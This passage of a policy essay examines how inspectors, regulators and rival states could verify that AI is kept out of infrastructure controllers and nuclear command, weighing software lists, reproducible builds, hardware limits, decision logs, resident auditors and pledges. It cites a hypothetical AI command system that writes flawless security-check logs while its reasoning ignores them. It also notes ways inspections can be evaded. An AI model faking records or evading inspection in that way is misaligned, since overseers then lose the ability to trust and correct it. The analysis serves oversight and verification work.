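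Baker is cautiously optimistic about verifying AI treaties, but only those that cover training large models on thousands of specialised chips. Inspectors could count those chips, and the chips could keep tamper-evident logs of their activity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes moving the vast majority of AI chips into monitored sites to make such checks possible. These checks would not reveal a six-kilobyte model in a water plant. Baker's estimate of inspection costs assumes that ordinary chips offer no loophole, but a small control model can run on them.

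Other lessons from Baker apply better to control systems. All the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones, so a regulator could start with a few emergency shutdown systems and add others later. Inspectors can also check some things without seeing secrets. Under the New START treaty, they counted the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid the design. Finally, owners can make compliance easier to see. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites an argument by Hickey that future inspections will depend on making permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart. To show that AI is absent, owners would need to choose equipment that an inspector can easily check.

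### Lists of software and signed code

The easiest check is to ask the supplier. CISA and its partners advise owners to request a software bill of materials, which lists the components of a program. With a complete and honest list, an operator can identify which devices need attention. But the list records only what the supplier has declared, and the supplier may not know what is in a component it bought from someone else. The minimum contents of the list are the same for AI as for any other software, so a model might appear under an uninformative name.

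An inspector can get stronger evidence by comparing the program in a controller with its source code, the version that engineers write and read. Compiling the same source code twice often produces slightly different files, because the tools add details such as the time of compilation. In a reproducible build, engineers remove these differences. The inspector can then read the source code, compile it on a trusted computer and compare the result byte for byte with the installed program.

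A match proves that the installed program came from the code the inspector read, but it does not rule out an AI model on another chip or a program that later loads a model as data. A tampered controller could also show the inspector an unaltered copy while running a different program, so the inspector should read the memory chip directly. Many suppliers would refuse to show customers their source code, but a regulator could require them to show it to an independent laboratory.

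A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved a program and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that AI is absent, because a supplier can sign a program that contains AI. Signatures are most useful between inspections. If a controller accepts only programs that the regulator's laboratory has signed, an engineer cannot install an unapproved one without obtaining the key or defeating the check.

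### Hardware and wiring

Limiting a controller's hardware is the nearest equivalent to counting missiles. A language model with one billion numbers, each compressed to half a byte, fills 500 megabytes. A controller with only a few megabytes of memory and storage cannot hold it, whatever software an engineer installs. An inspector can confirm the capacity by examining the chips. But such a limit does not exclude the six-kilobyte network or stop the controller from taking instructions from a larger computer elsewhere.

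Fixed-logic circuits can exclude small models too. Their wiring determines what they do, so an inspector can compare the circuit with its design. The inspector also has to check the design itself, because engineers could build a small neural network into a fixed circuit. The inspector then seals the cabinet. After that, nobody can change the logic without replacing hardware, and a broken seal would reveal the change. Even a harmless improvement requires a new part, so this method suits simple protective functions better than a whole control room.

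Inspectors can also trace the cables into a plant and confirm that a data diode is installed so that data can only flow out. This shows that no outside model can send commands along that line, but it doesn't rule out a model already inside the plant. A radio scan can find a hidden modem that is transmitting, but not one switched off for the inspection.

### Records of human decisions

If a rule allows AI to advise but not to act, an inspector needs evidence that people made the decisions. A log can record who approved a command and how long they took. If an operator approved 900 commands in an hour, the inspector can conclude that nobody considered them properly. A slow approval is less conclusive, because the operator might have spent the time on something else or asked a chatbot what to do.

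NSCAI proposed that weapons with AI should produce records that others can authenticate and that international inspectors could spot-check if they suspected a violation. Authentication shows that nobody altered a record after the system made it, but not that the record was true. Fujimoto and Benz imagine an AI-enabled nuclear command system that produces flawless logs of security checks while its reasoning ignores those checks. Owners could reduce this risk by having a simple device with no AI record each press of the physical switch, though that record would prove only that someone pressed the switch, not why they did.

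### Outsiders who stay

An inspector who works at a site every day is harder to deceive than one who visits once a year. The NRC already stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. Even the United States and the Soviet Union accepted something similar. Baker describes how each sent 30 monitors to live beside the other's missile factories. The monitors checked anything leaving the site that was large enough to contain a banned missile, but did not enter the factories. New START dropped this arrangement, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

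AI companies have also begun to try resident outsiders. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. In November METR reported that an earlier Anthropic risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which an outsider could hardly have established from public documents. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

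Residents with access similar to METR's could look for forbidden AI in the systems that store model weights, though METR itself was not looking for it. They could watch how staff grant access and ask engineers which tools they use. They could still miss a model that only a few people knew about, or become too friendly with the company to report one they found.

### Declarations and whistleblowers

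A declaration is useful even if it might be false. Baker points out that a government that has to report details must tell more detailed lies, which are easier to disprove. Syria, for example, said it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital treatment rooms. The purpose listed in shipping documents was different, and the delivery stopped after the destruction of a building that the IAEA concluded was very likely a secret reactor. Similarly, an owner who must list every controller, its software version and its supplier gives investigators far more to disprove than one who only states that the plant uses no AI.

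Su and colleagues propose that nuclear-armed states publicly declare how they plan to integrate AI, and that they share good safety practices. Such exchanges might help engineers avoid dangerous designs, but a state could describe an excellent procedure and not follow it.

Whistleblowers can reveal violations that inspectors miss. According to Baker, the IAEA depends heavily on tips, mainly from national intelligence agencies, to find undeclared nuclear sites. But tips can be false, and people who know about a secret programme may stay silent for years. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, gave Western governments a detailed account only when he defected in 1989. A few engineers could add a small AI model to a warning system, so there would be far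 fewer potential whistleblowers than in the Soviet programme.

| Method | Operator checking its own plant | Regulator checking an operator | State checking a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software lists | Can demand them by contract | Can require them by law | Could receive one but not test it |
| Reproducible builds | Only with the supplier's code | Possible through a laboratory | Very unlikely |
| Hardware limits | Practical | Practical | Possible for a few agreed devices |
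| Cable and diode inspection | Practical | Practical for a sample of sites | Unlikely |
| Decision records | Practical | Practical | Possible if an independent device makes them |
| Resident outsiders | Can invite auditors | Already used at nuclear plants | Some precedent, outside missile factories |
| Declarations and whistleblowers | Staff can report problems | Can require reports and protect those who speak up | The most realistic option, alongside spying |

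### Staff who use AI without permission

Operators have the best access, but they may not know how their own staff use AI. In a 2024 survey of 31,000 people in 31 countries, Microsoft and LinkedIn found that 78% of those who used AI at work brought their own tools, and about half were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. In a 2025 global study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 57% of employees said they hid their use of AI and presented its output as their own work, and almost half admitted using it in ways that broke company policy.

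These surveys are not recent, and neither focused on infrastructure. Using a chatbot to write an email is very different from using one to adjust a pump. Still, the figures suggest that a manager's assurance that nobody uses AI is weak evidence.

The closest comparison from industrial plants is the SANS Institute's finding that owners were more confident that their control networks were separated than their checks justified. If many owners have not checked their remote connections, they are unlikely to have a complete record of AI use, which is harder to detect. A company can search its network traffic for visits to AI services, but this will miss AI use on personal phones. Anonymous surveys, and a promise not to punish people who report their own use, would probably reveal more.

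### What rival states have agreed

As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association still found no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on enforcing human control. UN resolution 80/23 only urges these states to report voluntarily on how they maintain that control. The 2024 Biden–Xi statement, the best-known bilateral one, is also weaker than it sounds. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* would not call it an agreement, and described it as getting the same sentence into both countries' accounts of a meeting.

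States would first have to agree on what NC3 includes. Su and colleagues explain that in China, NC3 refers mainly to the software for command-and-control systems, while the US definition covers a much wider set of infrastructure. If both governments declared that their NC3 contained no AI, their declarations would cover different equipment.

The means of checking have also weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and its inspection provisions ended with it. A November headline in Arms Control Today reported that nuclear-weapon states were consulting, but it did not mention AI. *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), in the same issue, called for security agreements that would turn human control from a broad principle into operational safeguards.

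### Whether unverifiable pledges are worthless

The argument against unverifiable pledges is that a state planning to cheat will make the same promise as an honest one, so its rivals learn nothing from the promise. Saltini and Pan add that a rule excluding certain AI systems would be very hard to verify. NSCAI opposed a ban on autonomous weapons partly for this reason. It expected that Russian and Chinese commitments would be empty and that the ban would therefore mainly put pressure on countries that obey international law.

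The treaty banning biological weapons shows that this concern is realistic. Fujimoto and Benz explain that states have failed to agree on formal verification after decades of negotiation because private companies are involved, many countries can do the research, and most of it also has peaceful uses. The same is true of AI. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a major power may break an unverified promise on a very large scale.

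NSCAI still wanted nuclear states to promise human control of launches. It acknowledged that nobody could verify these promises, but thought they "could still be stabilizing". This is consistent with its opposition to the weapons ban if the incentives differ. An army might win battles with autonomous weapons, whereas leaders who let a machine launch nuclear missiles would give up control over their most important decision. In 2024 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that replacing a human in that decision was currently impractical, according to Su and colleagues. However, self-interest will not restrain everyone. NSCAI noted that some leaders might trust a machine to carry out a launch order more than they trust their own officers.

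States can also learn something from evidence that falls well short of proof. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival excludes AI from launch decisions. It asks to watch a demonstration of the rival's procedures. A rival that really excludes AI would agree and perform convincingly 90% of the time, and one that is cheating would manage it 40% of the time. After a convincing demonstration, the chance that the rival excludes AI is:

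(0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 60%

That is enough to pass the one-half threshold at which exclusion became the better choice in the second of the two games described earlier. A promise that honest and cheating rivals would both certainly make leaves the estimate at 40%. So would a demonstration if cheats had learned to pass it as often as honest states do. Governments therefore gain more from several different kinds of evidence than from repeating one demonstration.

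A rival also could not check whether a state met Saltini and Pan's proposed limit on the risk of accidental launch, since the risk estimate would depend on secret details of the state's command system. The estimate would be more useful to the state itself, perhaps in a fail-safe review, because its own experts could see those details.

Pledges can also influence people inside the government that makes them. An officer can cite a public commitment when objecting to a new system, and legislators can ask whether the armed forces are keeping to it. But Su and colleagues report that officials from some governments without nuclear weapons worried that endorsing human control might make human decisions to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate, and that the United States left the principle out of a 2023 declaration on military AI when it sought those governments' support.

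A pledge to keep AI out is most credible for the launch decision, where breaking it would usually harm the state that made it. It is much less credible for early warning, where AI might give an advantage and outsiders would have almost no way to detect it. For power stations and water plants, a regulator can inspect the equipment and does not have to rely on the owner's promise.
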